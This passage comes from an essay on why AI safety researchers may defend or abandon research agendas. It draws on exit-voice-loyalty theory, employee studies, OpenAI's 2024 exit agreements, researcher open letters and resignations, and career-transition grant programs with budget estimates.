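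Specialists may have the most influence over the evidence about their agenda. Shleifer and Vishny mention division managers who lobby for projects and distort the data about them. Economists call the cost of such behavior "influence costs", and Fulghieri and Hodrick (2006) apply the idea to a manager who tries to make the sale of her own division less likely. A director who doesn't understand an agenda's mathematics has to ask the people whose jobs depend on the agenda whether it is making progress. Even honest specialists may choose measures that suit their methods. However, control over the evidence doesn't always protect an agenda. Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran the tests that showed the limits of its own sparse autoencoders.

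### Evidence that narrow skills shape opinions

The best-known evidence on skills and opinions is about government spending. In *An Asset Theory of Social Policy Preferences*, Iversen and Soskice (2001) argued that people with specific skills want more social insurance because they have more to lose if their job ends.

Iversen and Soskice tested this with surveys from 11 democracies, mostly from 1996, in which people said whether the government should spend more on unemployment benefits, health care and pensions, and whether it should support declining industries to protect jobs. They measured how specialized each person's occupation was partly by how finely an international classification divides that kind of work. Machine operators and assemblers, for example, were 8 percent of the workforce but had 18 percent of the categories. They also used a 1997 survey in which people said how hard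 it would be to find an acceptable job.

Iversen and Soskice found that people whose skills were one standard deviation more specific supported social spending by about a fifth of a standard deviation more, other things equal. The effect was about as large as that of income and appeared in all 11 countries. It could partly reflect education, since graduates may learn to distrust government spending. Controlling for education reduced the estimate from 0.23 to 0.14. People with specific skills also wanted less spending on the environment and the arts, so they did not simply favor more spending on everything.

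Lee (2007) found a similar pattern among American employees. But Emmenegger (2009), in *Specificity versus replaceability*, compared the theory with a rival view, associated with the sociologist John Goldthorpe, that specialists worry less about losing their jobs because employers find it hard to replace them. His survey data supported the rival view on laws that protect job security. Both views could be right, because a specialist may feel safe from being replaced and still want insurance in case her whole line of work disappears. Even a researcher whom nobody could replace has little protection if her institute no longer wants the work done.

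Streeck (2011), in *Skills and Politics*, objects that the theory misunderstands what makes skills portable. British and American craft unions represented workers with narrow skills but had little interest in public welfare. Their members' skills were portable because the unions were powerful enough to control training and make employers organize jobs around those skills, so members could find the same work at many firms. Busemeyer (2009) likewise argues that official certification helps determine how portable a skill is. If supporters of an alignment agenda persuade several organizations to hire for it, or establish a journal that outsiders respect, they could reduce its specialists' exit costs without changing what those specialists know.

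*The Two Faces of Worker Specialization* (Bárány and Holzheu, 2025) reports that among displaced workers in the United States and France, those whose skills were further from what most jobs required took longer to find work but earned more once they did. If this holds for researchers, a specialist who defends her agenda may be protecting herself mainly from a long job search rather than a pay cut.

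These studies make it plausible that narrow skills affect what people want, but the effects are moderate. The surveys also covered opinions about national policy, not whether respondents thought their own employer should continue a project or whether the project was any good.

### Evidence from research projects

Drug companies provide a closer comparison, because a clinical trial gives managers a clear point at which to stop. Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Young firms that had not yet developed a successful drug were more likely than established firms to move a candidate from phase 1 to phase 2. The pattern was stronger among young firms with plenty of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers with only one viable drug were reluctant to give it up, while those with several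 were more willing to drop the unpromising ones.

An institute with a single agenda resembles the young firms in the study, and a large lab with several agendas resembles the established ones. But the managers of a one-drug company were protecting the company as well as their own jobs, and many of them may have had fairly general skills. The study is therefore better evidence of the danger of having only one project than of the effect of agenda-specific skills.

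Managers tend to put off ending a project because doing so can demoralize the team and make people worry about their jobs, according to *R-and-D Project Termination Decisions* (Balachandra, Brockhoff and Pearson, 1996). The delay uses money that could have gone to better projects. Staff can therefore affect the decision without having to resist it.

The people who protect projects often come from outside the specialist staff. *Corporate Championing and Antagonism as Forms of Political Behavior* found champions of research projects in general management, marketing, production and customer service. These champions secured resources for their projects, protected them from termination, and were as likely to support weak projects as strong ones. Few of them can have been defending years of investment in a technical skill. In IRI's *Tell us about your termination metrics*, a forum for members of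 an industrial research association, one member blamed late decisions on "people being too married to their projects". Others mentioned optimistic sponsors and commitments to customers.

Most of this evidence comes from people who manage projects or decide when to stop them. *How Does Project Termination Impact Project Team Members?* points out that the people who work on a project probably see its failure differently. No study seems to measure how specific the researchers' skills are and then record whether they resist the end of their project.

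### Other reasons to defend an agenda

Specialists may defend an agenda because they understand it better than its critics do. Someone who has worked on a theory for five years may know that a disappointing result came from a fixable mistake, or that an apparent success elsewhere depends on an assumption that will fail. A director who dismissed her view as self-interested would lose the best information available.

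Organizations also tend to hire people who already believe in their work. Suppose five candidates put an agenda's chance of success at 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent, and the true chance is 30 percent. The candidates are right on average, but if the two most optimistic take the jobs, the staff's average estimate is 45 percent. They will defend the agenda too strongly even before they have learned any skill that depends on it.

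Staff may also defend an agenda they doubt because they expect its replacement to be worse. They may think the director is following a fashion, or that the new work would help build more capable AI without making it safer. Unlike the theorists in the ten-person example, who worried about their own prospects, these researchers might oppose the change even if they were certain to benefit from it.

| Reason for support | After a good outside offer | If the institute proposes a better replacement | Forecasts of the agenda's results |
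|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting pay and position | Falls | Changes little, unless their skills carry over | Too favorable, if the stake affects their judgment |
| Better understanding | Unchanged | Falls if they agree it is better | More accurate than outsiders' |
| Hiring of believers | Unchanged | Changes little | Too favorable from the start |
| Fear of a worse replacement | Unchanged | Falls | No particular error |

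Forecasts are the easiest of these to collect. An institute could privately ask its specialists, and some outsiders who know the field, to write down what they expect the next year's experiments or proofs to show. Christiano's estimate of how soon ARC might learn that its approach will fail is close to a forecast an institute could check later. If the specialists' forecasts prove more accurate than the outsiders', the director should give the specialists' support more weight, whatever they have at stake. If their forecasts are consistently too favorable, comparing new recruits with longer-serving staff would help show whether the optimism came from hiring or developed later. Optimism that developed later could come from attachment to the work as well as from rising exit costs.

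A director could also guarantee everyone's pay for two years after a change of agenda, with time to retrain. If staff trusted the guarantee and dropped their opposition, they had probably been worried about money or security. If they still objected, they might have sound doubts about the new agenda or love the old work.

Outside offers are hard to interpret. A researcher may get one because her agenda has just produced an impressive result, which is also a good reason to support it more. An offer also makes it safer to criticize her employer, so she may voice doubts she has had for years. The arrival of a new employer is a better test, especially if specialists give their views privately and are compared with researchers whose job prospects did not change.

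## Leaving, objecting or going along

A researcher who thinks her institute is on the wrong course can leave, try to change its direction or keep working and say nothing. The economist Albert Hirschman compared such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how members respond when a firm, government or other organization gets worse. He called leaving "exit" and protesting "voice".

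### Hirschman's argument

Exit and voice can both alert leaders to a problem, but easy exit can weaken voice. The people who care most about quality would be the most effective critics, but they are often the first to leave. Hirschman's example was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks and stopped complaining, while public money made up for the lost revenue. An institute with a long grant is in a similar position, because losing a critic does not reduce its income.

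Suppose six of an institute's ten researchers doubt its agenda, and three of the six can easily get jobs at a frontier lab. If those three leave and the institute does not replace them, the three doubters who remain are the ones with the fewest alternatives. Support for the agenda rises from four in ten researchers to four in seven, although nobody has changed their mind.

Being able to leave can also give a researcher's objections more weight, because leaders have a reason to listen to someone who might go. She can use this threat only if she would rather leave than put up with the present agenda, but would rather stay if the institute changes it. Suppose her job is worth $360,000 a year to her if the institute ignores her objections and $420,000 if it acts on them. Her best alternative must then be worth between those two amounts to her.

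| Outside option, after the cost of moving | If the institute ignores her | If it acts | Effect on her influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Stays | Stays | Cannot credibly threaten to leave |
| $380,000 | Leaves | Stays | Institute can keep her by changing |
| $430,000 | Leaves | Leaves | Has little reason to argue |

A very good outside option can therefore make her as unlikely to win the argument as a very poor one.

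Loyalty, by which Hirschman meant attachment to the organization, shifts these limits. If it makes staying worth another $40,000 in either case, the researcher who could get $430,000 elsewhere now has a reason to stay and argue. But the one who could get $380,000 would stay even if the institute ignored her. Loyalty delays exit, which gives an organization more time to hear its best critics, but its leaders may also take those critics for granted.

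### What counts as decline

Researchers may disagree about whether their institute is declining at all, whereas passengers can all see that a train is late, even if some mind more than others. After two years without a major result, one theorist may think the agenda has failed, while another thinks that hard mathematics normally takes this long. If the institute then redirects its work, the first will see the change as a recovery, but the second will see it as a decline.

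Decline is simplest to define separately for each person, as a fall in the value she places on the institute's work. That value is part of v in the stay-or-leave condition. It can fall because the institute changes its agenda or because she changes her mind about the existing one.

Under this definition, a wave of resignations after redirection does not show that the change was a mistake, because the people leaving may be those who were most attached to the old methods. A director has to find out why they left, which may be more useful than knowing how many did.

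### How employees respond

Hirschman's two responses leave out people who stay but stop trying. Farrell (1983), in *Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect as Responses to Job Dissatisfaction*, added neglect, which includes absence, lateness and careless work. He found that the responses differed in how active and how constructive they were. Voice, for example, is active and constructive, while neglect is passive and destructive. In this line of research, loyalty means waiting quietly for conditions to improve, which is narrower than the attachment Hirschman meant by the word.

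Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues (1988), in *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect*, tested whether people's earlier satisfaction with a job, the quality of their alternatives and their investment in the job predict how they respond to problems at work. Investment covered anything they would lose by leaving, such as training they could not use elsewhere, unvested pensions and friends at work. It includes agenda-specific skill but is much broader.

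In the first of three studies, 128 students imagined working for a supervisor who had begun to give arbitrary instructions. An attractive job offer raised their average inclination to leave from 2.4 to 5.7 on a nine-point scale. It also raised their inclination to object slightly, from 6.2 to 6.8.

The second study surveyed 473 union members at a communications company. The table gives the estimated change in each response, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the other two stay the same.

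| Predictor | Exit | Voice | Loyalty | Neglect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.43 | −0.07 | +0.33 | −0.11 |
| Investment in the job | −0.12 | +0.16 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Quality of alternatives | +0.23 | +0.28 | −0.04 | −0.05 |

The figures smaller than 0.1 are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Exit here includes thinking about quitting or looking for another job, so these are not resignation rates.

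A narrow specialist tends to have a large investment, which encourages voice (objecting), and poor alternatives, which discourage it. If she is one standard deviation above average on investment and one below on alternatives, the estimates imply 0.35 standard deviations less exit (leaving) and only 0.11 less voice. These figures call for caution because the three predictors together explained about a third of the variation in exit but only 8 percent of the variation in voice.

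The third study came closer to the distinction between general and specific skills. Eighty students worked in a simulated newsroom, where half had trained for their particular task and half had learned about newsroom work in general. Over three sessions the work got harder and the supervisor's feedback got worse. The students became more inclined both to leave and to object, and less inclined to wait quietly.

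At the end, each student chose one of four memos to send the supervisor. Of the 40 with specific training, 22 either asked for changes or said they were content to carry on, compared with 14 of the 40 with general training. The others asked for a transfer or said they had lost enthusiasm. One sentence in the paper reverses this result, but the counts in its table are clear. Ten minutes of training is a weak substitute for years spent on a theory, but the direction of the result fits the idea that specific skills tie people to their work.

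Better alternatives doubled the number who asked for a transfer, from 8 to 16, but did not increase the number who asked for changes (11 with good alternatives, 12 with poor ones). In the experiment's questionnaires, people with good alternatives had said they were more likely to object. Participants could send only one memo, so some who would otherwise have objected may have asked to transfer instead, much as Hirschman feared.

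When Rusbult and colleagues pooled their three studies, good alternatives predicted more exit and voice, but poor alternatives did not predict neglect. In *When Bureaucrats Get the Blues*, Rusbult and Lowery used a 1979 survey of American federal employees and also found that satisfaction and investment encouraged voice and loyalty and discouraged exit and neglect. All this evidence comes from what people said they would do or chose in a laboratory, and none of it concerns researchers who disagree about a research agenda.

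### Four positions in a dispute

The table applies these ideas to research staff. It uses belief in the agenda as a rough proxy for job satisfaction, although someone can doubt an agenda and still enjoy her job.

| | Believes in the agenda | Doubts the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Good outside options | Argues for it openly, and may leave if the institute drops it | Objects, then leaves if nothing changes, unless attachment to the institute keeps her there |
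| Poor outside options | Stays and defends it, from conviction, self-interest or both | Stays, keeps working and says little |

Support for a research agenda is most useful when it comes from a researcher who believes in it and has good outside options, because she would lose little if the agenda ended. She might still be wrong, and she may have become powerful through entrenchment rather than good arguments, but she is unlikely to hold her view because she fears unemployment. A believer with poor options may be just as honest and well informed, but her director cannot tell that from her support alone.

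A researcher who doubts the institute's work and has good job options elsewhere might leave at once. She is more likely to stay and argue if she values her colleagues or the institute's wider aim, and if she thinks she has a real chance of changing its direction. She risks relatively little by criticizing it, even if she angers the director. To keep such researchers, an institute has to act on some of their objections, because they can find work they believe in elsewhere.

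A researcher who doubts her agenda and has poor outside options has another reason to stay silent. If she persuades her director that the agenda is failing, she could lose her job, like the specifically trained worker who doubted her agenda but still wanted it to continue. The employee studies do not cover this reason. They mostly concern problems such as a bad supervisor, where a successful complaint improves the employee's own job.

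A specialist who raises no objections may still work diligently, because people with large investments reported less neglect. A director may therefore count her as a supporter. She might even defend the agenda when asked directly.

In both student experiments, investment encouraged people to speak up mainly when they were otherwise satisfied. This suggests that specialists who believe in an agenda will speak up more than equally specialized colleagues who doubt it. If an institute has five of each, and four believers but only one doubter speak up, the director will hear four voices in favor and one against from an evenly divided staff. Nobody seems to have measured how large this imbalance is in research groups.

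### OpenAI's exit agreements

An employer can also use a contract to make criticism expensive. In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize the company. According to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes, even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Those who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity, which was likely worth millions of dollars. Some had only a week to decide, according to Gizmodo.

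Unlike ordinary vesting, OpenAI's terms put shares that had already vested at risk. A departing researcher with $2 million in vested equity, for example, could sign an agreement to stay quiet and keep it, or refuse and risk losing the full amount, regardless of her skills.

The terms may have silenced more people than they kept at the company, since some employees might have learned of them only when they resigned. Those who signed could not publicly explain what had gone wrong, so their former colleagues and the public might learn only that they had left.

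Researcher Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI after losing trust in its leadership and refused to sign its exit agreement. He said refusing had cost him quite a bit of money, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in its documents. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he said he had not known about it. Gizmodo, citing Vox, reported that Altman had signed some of the documents containing such provisions.

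On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it had not canceled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. It released them from their promises not to criticize it, except where the promise was mutual, and said it would remove the language from future exit paperwork, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo presumably kept his vested equity, but he could not have counted on that when he refused to sign.

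### Speaking without leaving

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an open letter whose named signatories included Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal conduct, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. Confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

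The letter asked companies not to ban criticism about risks or punish it by withholding vested benefits. It also called for an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization, and for a culture in which staff could raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets. Finally, it asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

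Four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter did so anonymously, compared with two of the eight former employees. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that people speak more freely once an employer has less power over them. The one current employee who signed by name was Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind. Experienced interpretability researchers are in demand, so he probably had good alternatives, though that may not be why he was willing to use his name.

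Many more current employees signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026. It had 1,134 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies when Stan (2026) reported on it in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. They asked the American government for tools to slow AI development if necessary. Signing with a thousand colleagues is probably safer than signing with 12. The signatories also asked for government action that would apply to competitors, so signing was less of a challenge to any one employer.

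In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned publicly from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought that Anthropic's staff understood the risks better than OpenAI's, but that both companies were acting irresponsibly.

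Coxon had already moved to a competitor and found that it shared what he considered the main fault. Hirschman recognized that when rival organizations have the same defect, dissatisfied people can move from one to another without putting pressure on any of them to improve. This time Coxon left the industry, according to AFP's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

Two senior Anthropic researchers publicly agreed with parts of his warning and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI would kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads a team on overseeing models, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Both men are probably prominent enough to find other work easily. They were also supporting a criticism someone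 else had already made publicly, which may have been easier than making it first.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, describe a surge of public attention, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown. Resigning can therefore bring more attention to an objection when the person leaving is free to explain why.

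### From company conduct to research agendas

Public protests at AI companies are usually about the companies' conduct. Coxon resigned, but not because he thought interpretability or agent foundations was a dead end. Disagreements over a research agenda seldom attract journalists, and outsiders may be unable to judge the mathematics. Demski's part in the discussions before MIRI closed his team, for example, is known mainly because he mentioned them when he asked for funding.

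People may also give up more for a moral protest than for a dispute about methods. In a later essay, Hirschman wrote that he had treated voice mainly as a chore that people try to minimize. American protests after the invasion of Cambodia and the shootings at Kent State University reminded him that voice can be deeply fulfilling. A researcher is more likely to give up $2 million to warn the public about a danger to everyone than to tell a director that she finds sparse autoencoders disappointing.

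The effect of penalizing criticism should carry over better, even at a nonprofit that has no shares to take away. A theorist who says her agenda has failed may offend the few people who can vouch for her to another employer, and so worsen her outside option. This risk is smaller for someone with friends at several organizations.

An anonymous channel like the one the 2024 letter requested would protect her less on a small team than at a large company. If only two people understand a proof well enough to criticize it, the director can probably guess which of them wrote the criticism. She might speak more freely to an outside reviewer who talks to the whole team and reports only the combined results.

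## Grants that pay for a change of direction

A researcher might admit sooner that her agenda is failing if someone would pay her to learn a new one. Several funders of AI safety work give career grants directly to individuals, so she would not need her employer's approval to apply.

### What a grant can cover

In the stay-or-leave condition, a grant mainly reduces m, the cost of moving. The specialist in the first example had lost faith in her agenda and would have been 5 better off in another job, but moving cost 10. A grant of slightly more than 5 would have been enough for her to leave. If she had still believed in the agenda, she would have needed more than 25. Of that, 15 would have covered lost rent, but she would lose the same rent again in every later period, so a single payment would not make up for it.

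A grant can pay for training, computing, a mentor's time and living costs during a job search. It cannot make an employer hire the recipient afterward, and a recipient whose visa depends on a sponsor still needs one. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and grant programs for people entering AI safety, cannot send money to some countries, including India and China.

Money can help a researcher produce work that outsiders recognize, though it cannot restore a reputation that took years to build. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants for work on risks to humanity's future, gave $40,000 to turn interpretability research from LessWrong into academic papers with the help of outside writers. *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024) reported that the two resulting papers were available as preprints but that neither seemed to have appeared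 in a conference or journal.

### A nine-month budget

Suppose a theorist leaves a nonprofit that paid her $170,000 a year and needs nine months to produce a first result in experimental alignment work. She spends three months learning to run experiments and reproducing a published result, four on her own experiment, and two writing it up and applying for jobs. She lives in an expensive American city and doesn't need a visa sponsor.

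| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Living costs | $100,000 a year | $75,000 |
| Income tax | Rough estimate | $25,000 |
| Health insurance | $700 a month | $6,300 |
| Computing | $2,000 a month for six months | $12,000 |
| Mentor | Two hours a week at $150 an hour | $11,700 |
| Courses and travel | Some courses and one conference | $5,000 |
| Total | | $135,000 |

If the result took three months longer, she would need at least another $27,000. About $106,000 of the grant replaces her salary, which would have been $127,500 over the same nine months, so she would still lose about $21,500. Someone who left a lab salary of $400,000 on the same grant would give up nearly $200,000, plus any unvested shares. The Long-Term Future Fund was often willing to pay people about 70 percent of what they could earn in industry while they tried alignment research for six months, but it was unlikely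 to pay that share to someone who could earn $300,000.

Retraining her would be much simpler for her old employer, the nonprofit. If it kept her on salary, it would need only $28,700 more for computing, a mentor, courses and travel, although it would get little useful research from her at first.

The budget also ends at a bad time to judge her. In Jovanovic and Nyarko's model, an expert who switches to a better method does worse on her first project and better on her second. A funder or employer that looks only at the first result may conclude that the move was a mistake.

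### Programs that pay individuals

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is open to people at any career stage in any country, including those who already work on catastrophic risks. It will pay for graduate study, unpaid internships or independent study. Its examples of possible grantees include a former senior engineer at an AI company who wants six months to explore safety work and a professor who wants a year's sabbatical. It gave about $6.7 million for such plans from 2022 to 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Support for career development and transitions*.

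BlueDot Impact's *Career Transition Grants* are for people who will work full-time on the change and can show they have already started. Recipients send weekly updates and get advice and, where possible, useful introductions. The program generally does not pay for degrees. Its average grant is about $63,000, less than half of the nine-month budget. People who need less than $20,000 can apply for a rapid grant instead. According to BlueDot Impact's *Grants*, the organization has made 1,359 of these, averaging about $3,200.

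The Long-Term Future Fund announced in 2026 that it was closing because its managers wanted to do other work. According to EA Funds, it had made more than 820 grants since 2017, totaling just under $35 million. EA Funds has started the Transformative AI Fund to support similar early-stage projects. *Closing the LTFF* explains that the old fund's managers will direct up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through a new platform for donors. That platform planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round and accepts applications from individuals, according to *Lightcone Commons*.

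Manifund gives budgets to people who know the field and lets them choose whom to support. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. Manifund also handled payments for a $1 million round in July 2026 that offered funding for career transitions, among other things, according to its *grantmaking.ai*.

| Program | Amount | Length | Published outcomes |
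|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | No stated limit | Depends on the plan | Profiles of four recipients |
| BlueDot career transition grants | $20,000–$200,000 | Agreed with each recipient | Number and total value of grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | About $43,000 on average | Often 3 to 12 months | Some progress reports and an outside review |
| Transformative AI Fund | Usually below $150,000 | Depends on the project | First report due by the end of 2026 |
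| July 2026 round paid through Manifund | $5,000–$50,000 | Depends on the project | None yet |

Some fellowships offer colleagues and mentors as well as money. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Ryan Kidd credits PIBBSS, a research program that brings other disciplines into AI safety, with helping experienced academics from outside computer science put their skills to new use. Kidd's own program, MATS, lasts 10 weeks, with an optional four-month extension. He thought Connectors, who develop new approaches, would ideally get 12 to 24 months. A nine-month grant may therefore be long enough to learn someone else's experimental methods but too short to develop a new agenda.

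There is little evidence on what recipients achieve. Coefficient Giving's four examples all found work related to catastrophic risks, but a funder naturally chooses successful people to profile. The outside review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021), covered 23 grants from those years. Sempere judged that 11 had done as well as expected or better and six had done worse, and he found too little information to judge the other six. He relied mostly on quick web searches, and when he followed up with some grantees he learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find. The grants also paid for projects as different as educational videos and a community center in Moscow, so the results are weak evidence about career changes in particular.

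### Entering, continuing and switching

Many of these grants help people enter alignment from another field. The Long-Term Future Fund gave one person $70,000 to study interpretability for six months with a professor's advice, and gave another person $61,000 for a six-month move into AI safety. An earlier $60,000 grant supported a year-long move from theoretical computer science, according to Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021).

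Other grants let researchers continue the same work without an employer. John Wentworth received $200,000 for another year of research on natural abstractions, a theory about which concepts different minds would learn. Demski's grants after he left MIRI served the same purpose. Such funding can reduce a researcher's dependence on her employer but not on her research agenda.

Grants for people who already work on one alignment agenda and want to learn another are very hard to find. Zhang and colleagues published grant purposes covering 11 months, and none describes such a move. Neither does any title among the 146 grants in Manifund's 2025 cycle. The closest Manifund title was for a $32,000 grant to support a three-month career transition into AI safety and software engineering. Some grants for a change of agenda may still exist, because short descriptions can omit that detail and some grants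 were private.

Coefficient Giving's rules don't exclude an alignment theorist who wants to learn experimental work. She may not think to apply, because the program's description is mostly about people entering a field, or she may prefer to change direction while her employer pays her, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did. A funder could find out which reason applies by advertising a few grants specifically for switching agendas.

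Funders also influence researchers' choices by deciding what to stop paying for. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standards for interpretability grants, partly to encourage work on other agendas. That makes it harder for interpretability specialists to continue their work, but it does not help them pay for learning something else.

### Awards for established scientists

Other sciences have awards for this kind of move. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has offered senior fellowships to experienced scientists who want to make major changes in research direction (NIH, *Ruth L. Kirschstein National Research Service Award (NRSA) Individual Senior Fellowship*). Applicants needed at least seven years of research experience after their doctorate (NIH, *F33 Guide for Reviewers*, 2009).

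A second NIH award pays established scientists to learn new skills full-time or part-time, usually for no more than a year. NIH's *The Career Enhancement Award (K18)* limits it to American citizens and permanent residents. One version, for research on hearing and communication, offered salary up to a federal limit plus $40,000 a year for research costs, according to HigherGov's *NIDCD Research Career Enhancement Award for Established Investigators* (2024).

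The Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* (2026) pays a professor's academic-year salary while she trains in a mentor's laboratory. She gets $10,000 for research and travel, and the mentor gets $50,000 for research. Afterward she may be able to apply for up to $1.5 million over five years to work in her new field. Funding can therefore continue past a weak first project, until she has had time to become good at the work.

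A Pivot fellow's university has to approve a year's leave, so she normally has a job to return to, unlike a theorist whose institute has closed. Such a theorist couldn't use the fellowship to move into machine learning anyway, because it accepts applications from computer scientists but doesn't support moves into computer science.

The size of the Simons award fits Myers's finding that scientists need a lot of money to change direction. But an award that large may mostly attract people who would succeed in any field, so their later achievements would not show how much the award had helped.

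### Retraining and wage insurance

The best evidence on whether paid retraining works comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American government program that paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for workers who had lost their jobs because of foreign competition. These workers were very different from research staff.

Schochet and colleagues (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed unemployment benefits. In the fourth year, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. Many had spent much of the period in training instead of working. They may also have entered the program because they had worse prospects, a difference that matching on recorded characteristics cannot fully correct for.

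Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, came closer to an experiment. Government investigators decided whether each group of workers qualified for the program, and some investigators were more lenient than others. Because workers could not choose their investigator, Hyman could compare people who got help with similar people who did not. Those whose cases were approved earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. The fading of this advantage is a reason to doubt that one period of retraining protects a researcher for the rest of her career.

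The program also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 or over who took a job at lower pay. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, subject to a cap. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared people on either side of the age cutoff. Eligibility raised employment by more than 10 percentage points when the effect was largest, and it increased total earnings, mainly because people returned to work sooner.

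If the theorist in the budget took a job at $130,000 instead of retraining, wage insurance on the same terms but without the limit would cost $40,000 over two years, less than a third of the cost of the grant. The insurance would suit someone who could already do a related job but did not want the pay cut. It would do little for someone who first had to learn a new field, and might lead them to take a job too early.

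Most of the workers in these studies were not researchers, and many had left manufacturing jobs that were disappearing, so the sums don't apply directly to alignment. The effect of wage insurance on the length of a job search is more likely to apply, since it doesn't depend on what people did before.

### Three objections

Some recipients would have changed direction without a grant. Coefficient Giving tries to avoid this by funding people who cannot get enough money elsewhere, or whose other funding is significantly restricted. BlueDot also supports people who would move anyway, provided the money would help them do it sooner or better. One Coefficient Giving recipient, who now evaluates AI systems for a biosecurity organization, estimated that he would have moved several months later without the grant.

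If only one recipient in four would have stayed put without a grant, each additional move would cost $540,000 at the budget's $135,000 per grant. The other three might still benefit by moving sooner, but that is worth much less. Selecting the strongest applicants could raise the cost of each additional move. Sempere thought that people who had already done the kind of work they proposed were more successful, but they may also be the most likely to continue without a grant.

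Another objection is that grants can keep people working on something they should give up. This objection applies most to grants for continuing the same work, and hindsight can be misleading. The Long-Term Future Fund supported one researcher for two years, at $40,000 every six months, while he and his colleagues developed sparse autoencoders. Zhang considered that research and similar work at Anthropic among the most meaningful advances in AI safety in 2023, though a senior researcher thought the Anthropic work was much more valuable. Google DeepMind was later disappointed with the method, but that does not show that the early grants were a mistake.

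Short grants give a funder regular chances to stop funding a project, but they pressure a researcher to report good news before each renewal. When a researcher is changing agendas, the funder could base the next payment on whether she has tested the new direction properly, even if the result is negative. BlueDot's structured check-ins allow a recipient to change or narrow her plan. BlueDot also asks for unused money back when a recipient takes a full-time job, which saves money but gives someone with several months of funding left less reason to take a job quickly. Letting her keep part of the unused money would work somewhat like wage insurance.

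Portable grants make leaving easier for everyone, so they could also draw away staff an institute needs, such as the experimenter most important to its new agenda. No one seems to have measured how often this happens. A funder could reduce the risk by paying the institute to retrain its own staff, or by letting a recipient delay the start of her grant, which the Simons Foundation allows for up to 18 months. Funding only people whose programs have already closed would be a mistake, because a specialist who doubts her agenda needs an alternative before she can safely say so.

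### How to test the grants

A funder could learn much more by also tracking the applicants it turns down. If reviewers scored every application, the funder could compare applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be similar, so later differences would mostly be due to the grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund shows how many applicants such a study might draw on. It paid 327 grants in 16 months and accepted 37.4 percent of applications (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023), which implies roughly 870 applications, only some of them for career changes. The fund also tended to approve a proposal if one manager was very excited about it and the others were neutral, so its decisions did not follow a single score.

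A lottery among borderline applicants would avoid that problem. With 100 winners and 100 losers, a study could reliably detect a difference of about 20 percentage points in the share working in their proposed new area two years later. Comparing applicants just above and just below a funding cutoff would require more people. Since few researchers switch alignment agendas in any year, several funders would have to pool their applicants or run the study for a long time.

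The funders should agree beforehand on what to record, including pay, months without work, other grants and independent ratings of each applicant's research. Applicants who lose the lottery may find money elsewhere, which would make the grant look less useful than it was. Web searches would miss too many people, as Sempere found, so the study would have to pay both winners and losers to answer surveys. Coefficient Giving has seen wide differences in how applicants for its careers funding track their results, so common measures would be useful even without a lottery.

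A lottery could also test whether exit costs affect researchers' opinions. Before the draw, all applicants would privately forecast the next year's results from their current agendas. The funder would ask again soon after announcing the winners, before anyone had started new work. If the winners became more pessimistic than the losers, the likely reason would be that they now had less to lose, since the winners were chosen at random. The test would cover only people who already wanted to move, and they may be less attached to their agendas than colleagues who didn't apply.
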